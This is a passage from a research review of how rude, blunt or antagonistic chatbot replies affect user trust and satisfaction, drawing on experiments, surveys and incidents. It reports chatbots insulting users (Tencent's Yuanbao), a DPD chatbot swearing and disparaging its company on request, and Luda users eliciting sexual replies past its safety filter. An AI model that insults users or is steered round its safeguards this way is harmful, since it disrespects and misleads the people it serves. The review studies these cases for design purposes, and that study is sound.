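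Participants also reported paying more attention to suitable replies (3.78 on a five-point scale) than to unsuitable ones (2.88), and ignoring unsuitable ones more often. The paper's text swaps the two averages for ignoring, but the sign of the test statistic agrees with Chen's conclusion. Chen suggests that users in a group chat may treat an unsuitable reply as if it were meant for someone else.

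People probably wouldn't ignore an insult in the same way. Chen was concerned with replies that ignore the user, make no sense, repeat themselves or contradict each other. A pointless remark about bread is easy to skip, but "you're pathetic" would probably stand out from four friendly replies. Showing five replies also makes an insult more likely to appear. If one reply in 100 is rude, the chance of at least one rude reply among five independent ones is about 4.9%. The design therefore suits a chatbot that often misses the point much better than one that is sometimes abusive.

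### When people just want something done

Users care less about fun when they are using a chatbot to get something done. For *Does Fun Matter?*, Wut, Chan and Wong (2024) surveyed people in Hong Kong in July 2024 and analysed answers from 158 who had come across a chatbot while shopping online. Neither entertainment nor warmth had a significant link with the user's experience or the quality of the service. The chatbot's competence was linked to both, and these in turn were linked to satisfaction.

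Wut and colleagues attribute the result to Hong Kong's practical, fast-paced culture. They surveyed nobody elsewhere, so it could just as well be that customer service is practical everywhere. The survey could also easily have missed a weak link between fun and service, because with only 158 people, even a simple correlation between two answers has to reach about 0.16 to be statistically significant.

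Other surveys have found that enjoyment matters, including in business settings. In *Exploring chatbot trust*, Alagarsamy and Mehrolia (2023) surveyed 435 users of four Indian banks' chatbots. They tested whether enjoyment builds trust, on the theory that people trust a system more when using it is rewarding in itself. A group of factors that included enjoyment, usefulness, service quality and perceived risk explained 38.6% of the variation in trust.

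In the same survey, trust explained only 13.6% of the variation in satisfaction. Many customers must have been satisfied with a chatbot they didn't particularly trust, or dissatisfied with one they did.

Dinh and Park (2023) surveyed 377 people and found that those who used chatbots for pleasure felt more strongly that someone was there. This feeling was linked to wanting to use the service, but had no significant link with practical motives. Enjoyment may therefore matter most when people want company. Travel and shopping surveys also often include enjoyment, since browsing for hotels or shoes can be a pastime.

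In surveys that compare enjoyment with usefulness, usefulness often matters more to users. *Satisfaction with the Use of Chatbots* compared 88 people who had grown up with digital technology with 225 who had not, and usefulness was the most important influence on satisfaction. Pitts and Motamedi (2026), in *What Drives Students’ Use of AI Chatbots?*, studied current conversational AI tools using a model that included enjoyment and trust, and usefulness was the strongest predictor of whether students intended to use the tools for learning.

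None of these surveys included questions about insults. Customers who get no benefit from a bank chatbot's jokes have even less reason to tolerate contemptuous replies, but this is an inference from what people said about fun. The setting also affects what users consider a fault. In the Google Play reviews, going off topic was one of the most common complaints even about chatbots with no particular task.

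### Why questionnaire answers don't show cause

Most of these surveys asked the same people at one point in time how much fun a chatbot was, how satisfied they were and whether they trusted it. The answers show which opinions go together but not which one causes the others.

Suppose fun increases satisfaction, with a path coefficient of 0.6, and satisfaction increases trust, with a path coefficient of 0.5. The model predicts a correlation of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 between fun and trust. If both effects are reversed, so that people who trust a chatbot are more satisfied with it and satisfied people remember the conversation as more fun, the predicted correlation is still 0.3. Both models fit the survey answers equally well, so researchers have to choose between them using theory or other evidence.

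A third possibility is that fun and trust don't affect each other. People who like chatbots in general may give high marks for everything. If this general liking has a correlation of 0.6 with each rating and nothing else connects the two, fun and trust will have a correlation of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. That is close to the correlation of 0.37 between trust and satisfaction among the Indian bank customers (13.6% of the variation).

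*Mind the Style* (2026) found that people who used chatbots more often were more satisfied with the conversation, even though they were less likely to succeed at the task. Their satisfaction can't have come simply from better results. They may have been easier to please or fonder of chatbots to begin with, which is a reason to take general liking for chatbots seriously as a source of satisfaction.

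Placinta found that reviewers who called their chatbot by name gave it 4.08 stars on average, about one star more than those who called it "it", "he" or "she". Using a name might make people more attached to a chatbot, but people might also use the name because they already like it. Some of the difference could also come from better apps encouraging users to choose a name.

Researchers can separate these explanations by assigning people at random to a polite or a rude chatbot, because the two groups should then be equally fond of chatbots at the start. Random assignment also deals with a problem in surveys of current users, which leave out people who have already quit. Suppose 100 people try an insulting chatbot, and 70 hate it and delete it on the first day. If 27 of the other 30 enjoy the insults, a survey of current users will find that 90% like the chatbot's manner, although only 27%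 of those who tried it did.

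## What rudeness does to trust and satisfaction in experiments

In experiments that vary a chatbot's manners, blunt and rude wording makes people angrier, and friendly wording can raise both satisfaction and trust. There is much less evidence on how insults affect trust.

### Changing only the wording

To test the effect of tone, researchers write versions of a reply that give the same information in different words. For example, someone whose printer has stopped might read "The paper tray is empty. Could you fill it?" or "The paper tray is empty. Did you even look?" If participants are randomly assigned to a version, any difference in their ratings comes from the wording or from chance.

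It is hard to change a reply's tone without changing its content. If the polite version also explained how to open the tray, people might prefer it because it was more useful. The rude version above also accuses the user of carelessness.

Researchers usually measure satisfaction and trust with rating scales, often from 1 to 7. They can also observe trust, for example by letting people stake money on a chatbot's advice. They measure reactance, the urge to resist when one feels ordered about, by asking whether a message made people angry or threatened their freedom to choose. Some people react so strongly that they want to do the opposite of what the message recommends.

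To compare results from different scales, researchers divide the gap between two averages by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings spread:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

An experiment needs about 16/d² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d. That is 64 people per group if d is 0.5 and 400 if d is 0.2. Researchers need far fewer people if everyone tries both versions, because they can compare each person's two ratings. If those ratings have a correlation of 0.5, about 32 people in total are enough, instead of two groups of 64. But people who try both a blunt version and a polite one are more likely to notice the difference and guess what the experiment is about.

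### A chatbot that corrects people

*Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) tested how people react when a chatbot tells them to change their plans. Its 158 participants in the United States each imagined two situations. One affected only themselves, such as what to eat or buy, and the other affected society, such as whether to vote or how to water the garden. In both, they told the chatbot about an unwise plan, and GPT-4o wrote a correction of one or two sentences.

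The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbot styles. The direct chatbot (51 people) said what not to do, for example "You should not use a hosepipe", and what to do instead. The polite chatbot (55 people) suggested an alternative and left the choice open. The third chatbot (52 people) seemed to let a criticism slip before correcting itself, which the researchers call verbal leakage. To someone who wanted a new television, it described the purchase as "a, um, less necessary—I mean—a large TV".

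Participants rated each reply from 1 to 7 and described in their own words how it affected their plans. One researcher, who did not know which style each person had received, sorted these answers.

| Measure | Direct | Polite | Verbal leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Guilt | 2.29 | 2.10 | 2.53 |
| Surprise | 2.26 | 1.87 | 2.52 |
| Threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
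| Attention and thought | 3.28 | 3.39 | 3.48 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Answers describing a change of plan | 10.8% | 32.7% | 22.1% |
| Answers describing no effect | 52.0% | 27.3% | 40.4% |

The polite chatbot made participants feel significantly less angry and less threatened than either of the others, and it was also the most persuasive. The difference in anger between the direct and polite styles was d = 0.70, which means that if one person were picked at random from each group, the one with the direct chatbot would be angrier about 69% of the time, assuming the ratings follow a bell curve. But the anger was mild, because the middle of the scale is 4 and even with the direct chatbot the average participant disagreed that the message had made them angry.

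People objected to the direct chatbot mainly because it seemed to give orders. "I don't want a technological parent," wrote one participant, who knew the program's advice was right but wanted to watch television to spite it. Direct replies were less persuasive in situations that affected society (2.39) than in personal ones (2.84), and several participants resented a chatbot telling them to vote.

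Some people called the polite chatbot "bland" or "generic", and one expected to forget its reply. Verbal leakage divided people more. One person found it "funny and disarming" and others compared it to a sarcastic friend, but another felt shamed and upset.

Cox and colleagues conclude that designers face a trade-off, because the style that provokes the least resistance may also be the least engaging. Their evidence about resistance is much stronger than their evidence about engagement. They did not ask people to rate their enjoyment or their wish to continue, and ratings of attention and thought did not differ significantly between the styles. Surprise ratings did differ, but the questions asked whether people felt "startled" as well as surprised, and the direct chatbot also scored higher than the polite one. People who mentioned being surprised by the direct chatbot usually meant that they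 disliked it. The evidence for boredom therefore comes mainly from written comments after two very short conversations. A bland style might matter more after a month of daily reminders, which this experiment could not test.

The statistics also make some results look more certain than they are. Each person rated two replies, but the analysis seems to treat the 316 sets of ratings as if they came from 316 people. The differences in anger and threat between the polite chatbot and the other two are large enough to remain statistically significant if each person counts only once, but smaller differences, such as the one in guilt, might not.

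Cox and colleagues also instructed the direct chatbot that it need not give reasons, while the other two were free to include them. They did this deliberately to make the direct style a clear threat to people's freedom, and they point out that participants mostly complained about style. But several participants wanted fuller replies, so some of the difference may come from content. The researchers did not design the direct chatbot to be rude, although some participants called it rude.

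The experiment did not include a trust questionnaire. One participant thought the odd wording of a verbal-leakage reply made it unreliable for making decisions, which suggests that an amusing style can still reduce trust.

### When politeness seems condescending

Bowman, Cooney and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring How Politeness Impacts the User Experience of Chatbots*, measured trust, liking and satisfaction separately. They built three versions of a chatbot that asks people to record their mood, which some people find intrusive. The direct version opened with "Rate your mood on a scale of 1-5." The passive version opened by apologising for bothering the user, and the personal version opened with "Great to see you!"

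All 39 participants, who were aged 18 to 35 and mostly at university, tried every version in varying order. They answered as if they were in a pleasant imaginary situation, such as having just received good feedback at work. They then rated each chatbot from 1 to 7:

| Rating | Direct | Passive | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | 5.13 | 5.64 | 6.05 |
| Liking | 3.46 | 3.97 | 4.77 |
| Satisfaction | 3.92 | 4.26 | 5.08 |
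| Trust | 3.33 | 3.64 | 4.21 |

The personal chatbot scored significantly higher than the direct one on all four measures. Its advantage was 1.31 points for liking and 0.88 for trust, so friendly wording seems to have increased liking somewhat more than trust. The passive chatbot was significantly more polite than the direct one but not significantly more liked or trusted.

In interviews afterwards, many participants found the passive chatbot too apologetic or condescending. Several saw no reason for an app they had chosen to install to apologise for doing its job. The passive chatbot also ended by telling users that recording their mood "wasn't too hard was it". One participant warned that this could hurt someone who had just written about a terrible day or a family quarrel, which would make the remark a contextual offence.

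The personal chatbot earned the most trust on average, but it made some people suspicious. When it wrote that certain information "would be helpful for me to know", one participant wondered what it was doing with the data. Others thought it was pushy.

Since everyone tried all three versions, this experiment is about as sensitive as one that gives each version to a separate group of 78 people, if a person's ratings of two versions have a correlation of 0.5. But the researchers tested many ratings without correcting for the number of tests, and the difference in trust between the personal and passive chatbots only just reached statistical significance. People rated the direct chatbot 5.13 for politeness, well above the middle of the scale. The experiment therefore compared a fairly polite chatbot with two politer ones, and it doesn't show what rudeness does to trust.

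Other experiments that Bowman and colleagues review had mixed results. Students preferred a polite teaching robot to a direct one and learned more from it. Older adults rated a polite and a direct health display almost the same, although most said in interviews that they preferred the polite one.

The right tone also depends on the message. In *What a Thing to Say!*, Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024) studied how robots should refuse requests. People considered direct, formal language more effective and more appropriate than indirect, informal language. A plain "I won't help with that" may therefore suit a serious refusal better than friendly hints.

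### A chatbot that is rude on purpose

In *Does it matter who is rude?*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, Ludlage (2026) had 104 participants, most of them young and well educated, chat with GPT-5-mini about everyday subjects. Each chatted for just over four minutes with a version that was either polite or instructed to be rude. Ludlage told some people that they were talking to a chatbot and others that they were talking to another participant. For the second group, the program waited before replying, to imitate human typing.

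Participants then rated 12 emotions from 1 to 5. The last two rows of the table combine six negative and six positive emotions:

| Rating | Polite, "chatbot" | Rude, "chatbot" | Polite, "human" | Rude, "human" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35 | 25 | 24 | 20 |
| Anger | 1.49 | 2.64 | 1.58 | 3.65 |
| Irritability | 2.14 | 3.44 | 2.08 | 4.15 |
| Negative feelings | 1.75 | 2.65 | 1.79 | 3.20 |
| Positive feelings | 3.17 | 2.57 | 2.95 | 2.67 |

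A rude chatbot annoyed people even when they knew it was a machine. Tone accounted for about a third of the variation in negative feelings, a large effect for a few minutes of text. It affected positive feelings much less, so people became more irritated but did not lose all interest.

Rudeness raised anger by 1.15 points when people thought they were talking to a chatbot and by 2.07 when they thought they were talking to a person. This fits the idea that people take an insult less personally from a machine, but the evidence is weak. Ludlage tested all 12 emotions for such a pattern. Even if no real pattern existed, 12 independent tests would have a 46% chance of producing at least one significant result. A combined test of all the emotions found no significant pattern.

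The experiment could also have missed a real difference. With 104 people in four groups, it could reliably detect a gap between the two effects of rudeness only if the gap exceeded about 1.1 standard deviations. Also, ten of the 44 people who were supposed to believe their partner was human openly doubted it.

When participants described the conversation in their own words, several of those who knew their rude partner was a chatbot called it funny, sassy or entertaining, while others were annoyed or even sad. Those who thought it was human were mostly irritated. Ludlage used ChatGPT to summarise these answers and gives no counts, so it isn't clear how common amusement was. The results also leave out anyone who quit in annoyance.

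The rude chatbot was dismissive, challenged people's statements and disagreed with them. Ludlage argues that an unfriendly tone would not be believable without some conflict. The conflict makes the conversation more realistic, but some of the anger may have come from the disagreement.

Disagreement can lower trust even without rudeness. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) compared chatbots that supported people's opinions, opposed them or gave a balanced view. Average trust among the 83 participants was 5.49 for the balanced chatbot, 5.17 for the supportive one and 4.56 for the opposing one, which was significantly lower than both others. Participants also complained that the opposing chatbot was rigid and did not keep to a consistent position, so they may have distrusted the way it argued as well as its disagreement.

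To separate the effect of rudeness from that of disagreement, an experiment needs at least four chatbots: one that agrees politely, one that agrees rudely, one that disagrees politely and one that disagrees rudely. Suppose trust averages 5 when a polite chatbot agrees, 4.2 when it disagrees and 3.5 when a rude one disagrees. A researcher who compared only the polite chatbot that agrees with the rude one that disagrees would attribute the whole 1.5-point drop to rudeness, although disagreement caused 0.8 of it.

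Ludlage measured neither trust nor satisfaction, so the thesis can't show whether amused users would rely on the chatbot or use it again. Rudeness can also be useful without being pleasant. Cox and colleagues describe a study of a robot that encouraged people to exercise. The impolite version made people feel more competitive and exercise harder, while the polite version seemed friendly but sometimes insincere.

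### Swearing at a mistake

A machine can swear without insulting anyone. In *Oh F**k! How Do People Feel about Robots that Leverage Profanity?* (Shippy, Zhang and Fitter, 2025), a robot swears at its own clumsiness. The researchers filmed a wheeled robot with one arm as it bumped into a table, knocked over a cup and dropped a pen, then edited each video so that the robot stayed silent, said something mild such as "Oops", or swore.

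In the first experiment, 76 American students watched all the versions and rated the robot after each. They rated it warmer, more competent and more likeable when it commented on the mistake than when it stayed silent. Compared with a mild remark, swearing made the robot seem funnier and closer to them, but it also caused more discomfort and made the robot slightly less likeable.

Much of that discomfort came from the word "Goddamnit", which some students objected to because of its religious meaning. When the researchers left out the videos of the robot bumping the table, where it used that word, swearing and mild remarks no longer differed significantly in discomfort or likeability. They chose this comparison after reading the students' comments, so it is less reliable than one planned from the start.

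Two further experiments, one with 98 American adults online and one with 52 people who met the robot on a campus, also found few significant differences between swearing and mild remarks. This doesn't prove that the two have the same effect, but a strong general dislike of swearing would probably have shown up. The first group had an average age of about 20 and was comfortable with bad language, so an older or more religious audience might react differently.

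Shippy and colleagues cite a card-game study that compared robots that swore, cheated and insulted people. Players found the swearing amusing, but the cheating and insults left lasting bad feelings. This is direct evidence for treating swearing and insults separately. A chatbot that calls the user an idiot attacks the user's wish for respect, which it doesn't do by writing "Damn, I got that wrong" about its own mistake.

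The first swearing experiment had no rating for trust. The closest was competence, since people have more reason to rely on a robot that seems able to do its job.

### Why people may like a flawed robot

Mistakes can make a machine more likeable. In *To Err Is Robot* (2017), Mirnig, Stollnberger and colleagues programmed a humanlike NAO robot to make mistakes with some people and to work perfectly with others. People liked the faulty robot significantly more, according to the World Economic Forum's *We find faulty robots more likeable. This is why* (2017). Electronics360 reports that participants did not rate it as less intelligent or less humanlike.

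A small mistake may make a robot less intimidating or more entertaining than one that does everything right. It can also give people something to laugh about when nothing important depends on the robot. These explanations would not apply to a serious mistake, such as losing someone's savings.

The researchers measured how much people liked the robot and how intelligent and humanlike they found it, but not whether they trusted it. People often like a friend who is always late without relying on that friend. The result therefore gives little reason to build faults into a chatbot that gives advice. It gives even less reason to make one rude, because an insult is aimed at the user and a robot's clumsy mistake is not.

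The swearing experiments don't repeat this test because none of their videos showed a flawless robot for comparison. They do suggest that how a machine reacts to its mistake affects how much people like it. A silent failure hurt the robot's image more than the same failure followed by "Oops".

### One bad reply in a good conversation

Most users who are insulted by a chatbot had been having a good conversation with it, as Jianghan had before Tencent's Yuanbao stopped helping with code and became abusive. In a conversation with 19 replies worth 5 points and one insult worth 1, satisfaction would be 4.8 if it were the average of how users felt about each reply, so the insult would hardly matter. But if users remember mainly the worst moment, the whole conversation may feel closer to 1.

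Theories of expectation predict that a bad reply hurts more when people did not expect it. Cox and colleagues use the term "negative expectancy violation" for an act that is both unexpected and unwelcome. A simple version of the idea is:

reaction = experience − expectation

Suppose a user rates manners out of 7, and expects a 6 from a chatbot that has always been courteous but only a 3 from one that has been cheeky from the start. An insult that feels like a 1 gives a reaction of −5 to the courteous chatbot and −2 to the cheeky one. Research that Cox and colleagues review provides some evidence for this, as people resisted commands less if they had been led to expect an assertive machine.

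Earlier kindness could also help a chatbot, because a user who has grown fond of it may excuse a lapse that would make a new user leave. Mou, Ye and Ma (2026), in *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots*, tested both possibilities with bad investment advice. They expected people to feel more betrayed by a friendly chatbot but also to forgive it sooner.

Their 132 students in Shanghai played a game in which a chatbot called Tobi recommended digital artworks. A person secretly wrote Tobi's messages, using prepared scripts. In each of seven rounds, students received 100 virtual coins and decided how many to let Tobi invest. After seeing the result, they rated their trust in Tobi from 0 to 10. The researchers had arranged for the investments in rounds 4 and 6 to lose money:

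| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 (loss) | 5 | 6 (loss) | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust rating | 7.40 | 7.81 | 8.23 | 6.18 | 7.34 | 5.53 | 7.06 |

Trust in Tobi rose gradually by a total of 0.83 points over three successful rounds, then fell by 2.05 after a single loss. One good result restored 1.16 points, or 57% of the drop. After the second loss, one good result restored 85% of the drop, but the final rating was still lower than the first. More good rounds might have restored the rest, but the game ended too soon to tell.

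The students' behaviour changed much less than their ratings. After the first loss, their trust rating fell by 25%, but their average investment fell by only 7%, from 76.25 coins to 70.95. After the second loss they invested more than before, probably because it was the last round and they decided to gamble. People may keep using a chatbot they have just rated badly, especially when they are risking only virtual coins. The rating may have reflected disappointment about the loss as well as trust in Tobi.

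Tobi spoke to about half of the students as an equal, calling them "friend", and to the others as a servant, calling them "master". Students invested more in the first round with the friendly version (76.00 coins against 65.72), although they did not rate it as more trustworthy. After the first loss, its trust rating fell by 1.53 points, compared with 2.58 for the servant. The friendly manner seems to have reduced the drop in trust, contrary to the prediction that people would feel betrayed.

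The paper's detailed results don't support the claim, also made in its summary, that the friendly chatbot helped repair trust. Neither the ratings nor the investments recovered significantly faster with the friend than with the servant. The two versions also ended with almost the same score on a longer trust questionnaire, 3.67 out of 5 for the friend and 3.74 for the servant.

Mou and colleagues suggest that people judge a servant's mistakes more harshly because they expect a servant to be competent. If they are right, an insult from a friendly chatbot might do more damage than the same words from a formal one, because people expect a friend to be kind. Their experiment can't test this, because Tobi gave bad advice but stayed civil throughout.

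The available experiments don't show how a single insult affects trust in a chatbot that has been polite until then, or whether that trust recovers. Ludlage's chatbot was rude from the beginning, and the card-game study tracked people's feelings rather than their trust. A better test would give everyone the same 20 useful replies and add one insult for a randomly chosen half of the participants. Researchers would measure trust before the insult, right after it, and again after ten more useful replies.

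### Apologies and explanations

Such an experiment could also test whether an apology helps. Mou and colleagues did not compare different responses to failure. In their sample scripts, Tobi just reports the loss, starting with "Uh-oh, friend!" or "Regrettably, Master!" Trust therefore recovered after better results, without an apology or explanation, but an apology might still have helped.

Mou and colleagues review research on trust between people, which suggests that an apology usually helps when someone has shown a lack of skill but may backfire when they have been dishonest. Bad investment advice looks like a lack of skill, while an insult looks more like a lack of goodwill, so a method that repairs trust after a wrong answer may not work after an insult.

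In an experiment with a simulated driving assistant, which Bowman and colleagues describe, polite wording improved the experience when the system worked but made it worse when the system failed. Someone about to miss a motorway exit probably wants a short, clear instruction more than courtesy. However, research cited by Shippy and colleagues found that people forgave a robot's mistake more easily when the robot acknowledged it with friendly humour.

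An explanation can help by changing what people think caused the failure. People often try to repair trust by blaming something temporary and outside their control, as Tencent did with its "low-probability anomaly" explanation. This may reassure users that Yuanbao had no grudge against them, but if they accept that it can malfunction without warning, they also have a reason to doubt the code it writes.

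## Why the same rude reply amuses some users and offends others

Ludlage's rude chatbot amused some people and upset others. Reactions depend on the situation as well as on taste. It matters whether the user asked for or provoked the insult, and whether the chatbot is mocking the user, itself or somebody else. Someone passing the time may enjoy cheek that would infuriate them if they were chasing a refund, because an insult is easier to laugh off when nothing depends on the answer.

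### When an insult is funny

The psychologists Peter McGraw and Caleb Warren argued in *Benign Violations* (2010) that people are amused when something seems both wrong and harmless. A violation is anything that breaks a person's sense of how things ought to be, even a pun that misuses a word. Without a violation there is nothing to laugh at, and people are upset instead if the violation doesn't seem harmless.

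A violation can seem benign because another rule allows it, as with insults at a comedy roast, or because people care little about the rule it breaks. In one of McGraw and Warren's experiments, people read about a church that raffled off an SUV to attract members, and those who didn't go to church were more amused than churchgoers. Distance also makes a violation seem more benign, which is why a blunder is funnier when it happened to a stranger.

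A joke bot might answer a badly typed message with "Did you write that with your elbows?" The theory predicts that the user will laugh. They opened the app to be insulted, so the remark is acceptable as part of the game, and the typing error does no harm.

The same person then has ten minutes left to submit a visa application, mistypes a question about it and gets the same reply. The theory predicts that they will be angry, because they are not playing a game, they still don't have an answer, and mistakes now matter.

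A nine-year-old who is struggling to learn to write may not realise that the reply is a joke, and may already be ashamed of what it mocks. Classmates reading over the child's shoulder might still laugh, because the insult is not about them. Something similar presumably happened in Dublin, where pupils stored insults about each other in SimSimi.

The theory is better at explaining laughter than at predicting it. If the visa applicant laughs, a defender can always say that the insult must have seemed benign. To test the theory properly, researchers have to measure how threatening people find a situation separately from how funny they find the joke. But the theory does fit the complaints that Cox and colleagues' polite chatbot was bland, since a reply that breaks no rule is unlikely to make anyone laugh.

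### What Luda's users posted

When the Korean chatbot Luda appeared, its users set up an online forum to share screenshots of their conversations. For *Evaluating How Users Game and Display Conversation with Human-Like Agents*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied 639 of these dialogues, posted between 1 and 8 January 2021. Three researchers read each dialogue and the title of its post, then labelled its topic and what the user seemed to be testing. Their agreement was 0.65 on the first label and 0.60 on the second, where 1 is perfect agreement.

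| Apparent purpose | What the user did | Dialogues | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | Simply talked to Luda | 314 | 49.1% |
| Technical test | Repeated sentences, made deliberate typos, sent pictures or checked Luda's memory | 114 | 17.8% |
| Societal issues | Tried to draw out Luda's opinions | 72 | 11.3% |
| Dating game or "taming" | Tried to make Luda submissive or get sexual or emotional satisfaction | 64 | 10.0% |
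| Hate speech or harassment | Used abuse to see how Luda would react | 54 | 8.5% |
| Private information | Pressed for things such as an address or account number | 21 | 3.3% |

Users treated Luda as a friend or a romantic partner in 42% of the dialogues. Another 23% involved sexual harassment, hate speech or controversial issues. The topic did not always indicate the user's purpose. Some users talked about a controversial subject without meaning to test anything, and in some of these conversations Luda had raised the subject.

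Cho and colleagues did not interview the users, so we can only infer their reasons for posting from the posts. Some users were astonished that Luda had answered an ordinary question, such as a request for an address for ordering chicken, with what looked like someone's private information. Others had tried to get a bad reply and maliciously presented it as if Luda had been willing to behave that way. Some showed affection for Luda. Others showed off their skill at finding innocent-looking words that drew a sexual reply without triggering the safety system.

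The same outrageous reply can therefore shock one user and please another who was trying to provoke it. People who see only a screenshot may not be able to tell whether the user provoked the reply, especially if the earlier messages have been cropped out.

These shares don't describe Luda's conversations in general. The dialogues came from a single forum, where people post what they think is worth showing, and the researchers stopped collecting them when trolls began to arrive. The researchers also classified what users wrote, not how rude Luda's replies were.

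### The DPD chatbot

In January 2024, Ashley Beauchamp was trying to trace a missing parcel through the chatbot of the delivery company DPD. It couldn't help or put him through to anyone who could, so he began to play with it. At his request, it swore, wrote a poem about how useless it was and called DPD the worst delivery firm in the world. His screenshots got hundreds of thousands of views on X within about a day. DPD blamed an error after a system update and switched off the AI part of the chatbot.

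The swearing was benign for people who saw it because Beauchamp had asked for it, the chatbot was insulting itself and its owner, and the missing parcel belonged to someone else. Many of them had probably been stuck with a useless customer-service chatbot too. By this report's definition, the replies were not rude, because the swearing was welcome and showed the user no disrespect.

The joke embarrassed DPD. A company that judged its chatbot only by whether users were offended would miss this kind of failure. Beauchamp's amusement didn't mean he was satisfied, since he still had no parcel.

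### How often users are rude to chatbots

In November 2026, news reports said that a third of American users had sworn at or insulted a chatbot. The figure comes from the company Searchable, which analysed messages instead of surveying users. According to 24 Канал's *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ*, it examined 8 million messages to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini from September 2025 to September 2026. The company's summary, quoted in NEWStalk 870's *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?*, gives the share of users as 33% and the rate as 19.1 derogatory words in every 10,000. This count may include some words that users aimed at other people or things.

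Surveys differ widely on how many people insult or swear at chatbots. heise online's *Men insult AI bots* reports that 6% of 1,005 respondents in a survey by the German industry association Bitkom said they had insulted their chatbot (9% of men and 3% of women). But according to the headline of TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT*, about a survey by the company Tidio, most people have sworn at a chatbot at least once. Swearing is a broader category than insults, "at least once" covers more than a year, and people may forget or deny what they typed while angry.

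Most user rudeness toward chatbots doesn't seem to be banter. *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為* (葉, 2026) reports that 52% of the abusive messages came after a chatbot failed to follow instructions, gave a wrong or invented answer, or misunderstood the user. Another 8% came after a refusal or a lecture. A chatbot that matched its users' tone would therefore often insult people whose request it had just got wrong. These users were rude first, but they weren't inviting an insult, and they may still need the answer.

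Searchable also found that chatbots resolved 31% of complaints that contained swearing and left 35% unresolved, compared with 41% and 24% of calm ones. (葉 gives 24% and 35% as the shares resolved, apparently confusing the two results.) The company's staff conclude that venting makes the outcome worse, but people may swear more when a problem is hard.

Searchable's percentages could arise even if swearing had no effect, because users may swear more often when a complaint is hard to fix. Suppose a chatbot fixes 55 of 100 easy complaints and 20 of 100 hard ones, whatever the user's tone, and users swear in 20 of the easy cases and 45 of the hard ones. The chatbot then fixes 20 of the 65 complaints with swearing (31%) and 55 of the 135 calm ones (41%), which matches Searchable's percentages. The experiments on tone described earlier, which found small and inconsistent effects on accuracy, are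 better evidence of whether swearing matters.

Users also insult other people while talking to a chatbot. Park, Jang and colleagues (2021) surveyed 645 people in South Korea for *Use of offensive language in human-artificial intelligence chatbot interaction*. Those who saw chatbots as more humanlike were more likely to use offensive words about acquaintances they disliked, ethnic groups and political parties. A chatbot that joins in might please such a user but is unlikely to amuse the people being insulted.

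Users in this survey also disagreed about how a chatbot should respond to bad language. The survey measured idealism, the belief that people can and should avoid harming others, and relativism, the view that no moral rule holds everywhere. Highly idealistic users liked a chatbot to intervene, while highly relativistic users preferred it just to react. One response to bad language is therefore unlikely to suit everyone.

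People disagree about whether it is wrong to be rude to a machine. Talker Research's *48% of Americans think you should speak politely to AI* reports that 27% of the 2,000 Americans surveyed thought it was fine to be rude to AI because it has no feelings. According to the theory of benign violations, these people should find it easier to laugh at a user who abuses a chatbot, though not necessarily at a chatbot that abuses them.

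Since 12 November 2026, Anthropic's usage policy has banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its Claude models. CubicleZombie (2026) notes in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty Toward Claude*, a post on the news site Slashdot, that users may still express ordinary frustration, criticise Claude and test it with hostile messages. An occasional outburst over a wrong answer would therefore not break the rule. The company acknowledges there is no evidence that Claude can suffer, but considers the uncertainty a reason for caution.

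### The argument for antagonistic AI

If some people enjoy or benefit from a disagreeable chatbot, developers could offer one deliberately. Cai, Arawjo and Glassman (2024), in *Antagonistic AI*, make the case for systems that argue, interrupt, criticise or insult. They think developers too readily equate a good assistant with a servile one. They partly blame training on human ratings, which favours immediate comfort over what might help users later. People already accept some discomfort when it serves a purpose, for example from a demanding coach, an opponent in a game or a devil's advocate at work.

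Cai and colleagues suggest that antagonism could entertain people, let them release bad feelings and prepare them for hostile encounters. It might also help them examine themselves, change their behaviour, improve their ideas or bond with others over a shared ordeal. The researchers distinguish adversarial antagonism, as in a game that one side must lose, from argumentative antagonism, which attacks ideas, and personal antagonism, which attacks the user's character, appearance or behaviour.

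The researchers first tried antagonistic prompts on themselves. One researcher described a personal difficulty and got a flippant reply saying, in effect, that they had better things to do with their time. The researcher put down the phone and did something else. The standard version of GPT-4 offered sympathy and a list of suggestions, which kept the researcher chatting longer without relieving the distress. Another researcher still regularly brainstorms with "Debbie Downer", a chatbot that harshly criticises every idea. The researchers also found insults easier to take when they were funny.

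The researchers then held a two-hour workshop with 17 people. Participants described how AI systems normally behave, listed the opposite traits and thought about where those traits might help. They called current systems apologetic and "very HR". Their opposites ranged from frank and proactive to "mean girls" and Microsoft's Tay. In five teams, they then designed imaginary products:

| Product | What it would do |
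|---|---|
| Holmes.ai | Step in when the user is about to make a bad decision, such as overspending on food delivery |
| Socioeconomicstatus.ai | Criticise the user's clothes, speech and posture through smart glasses, to help them seem of higher status |
| Coming-Out Assistant | Let young LGBTQ+ people rehearse for hostile reactions |
| Mirror AI | Encourage or challenge the user, depending on their mood |
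| Tough Love | Give brutally honest feedback at work |

Workshop participants thought of uses for antagonism, but nobody built and tested the products with users, so the workshop is not evidence that any of them would work. The participants came from university mailing lists and the researchers' own contacts, 11 of the 17 had a background that included computer science, and the organisers had asked them to look for benefits. Cai and colleagues say the workshop can't determine what effects such systems have, and they call for controlled experiments.

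The researchers' examples also make a much better case for disagreement than for insults. A devil's advocate can thoroughly criticise a business plan without calling its author an idiot. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to criticise their own draft as antagonistically as possible, its main criticisms were that they had neglected ethics and lacked evidence for the benefits. They felt defensive, then revised the paper. Those criticisms would presumably have been just as useful in a civil tone. Rehearsing for a hostile conversation is different, because the user needs to practise handling rudeness.

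### Consent, context and framing

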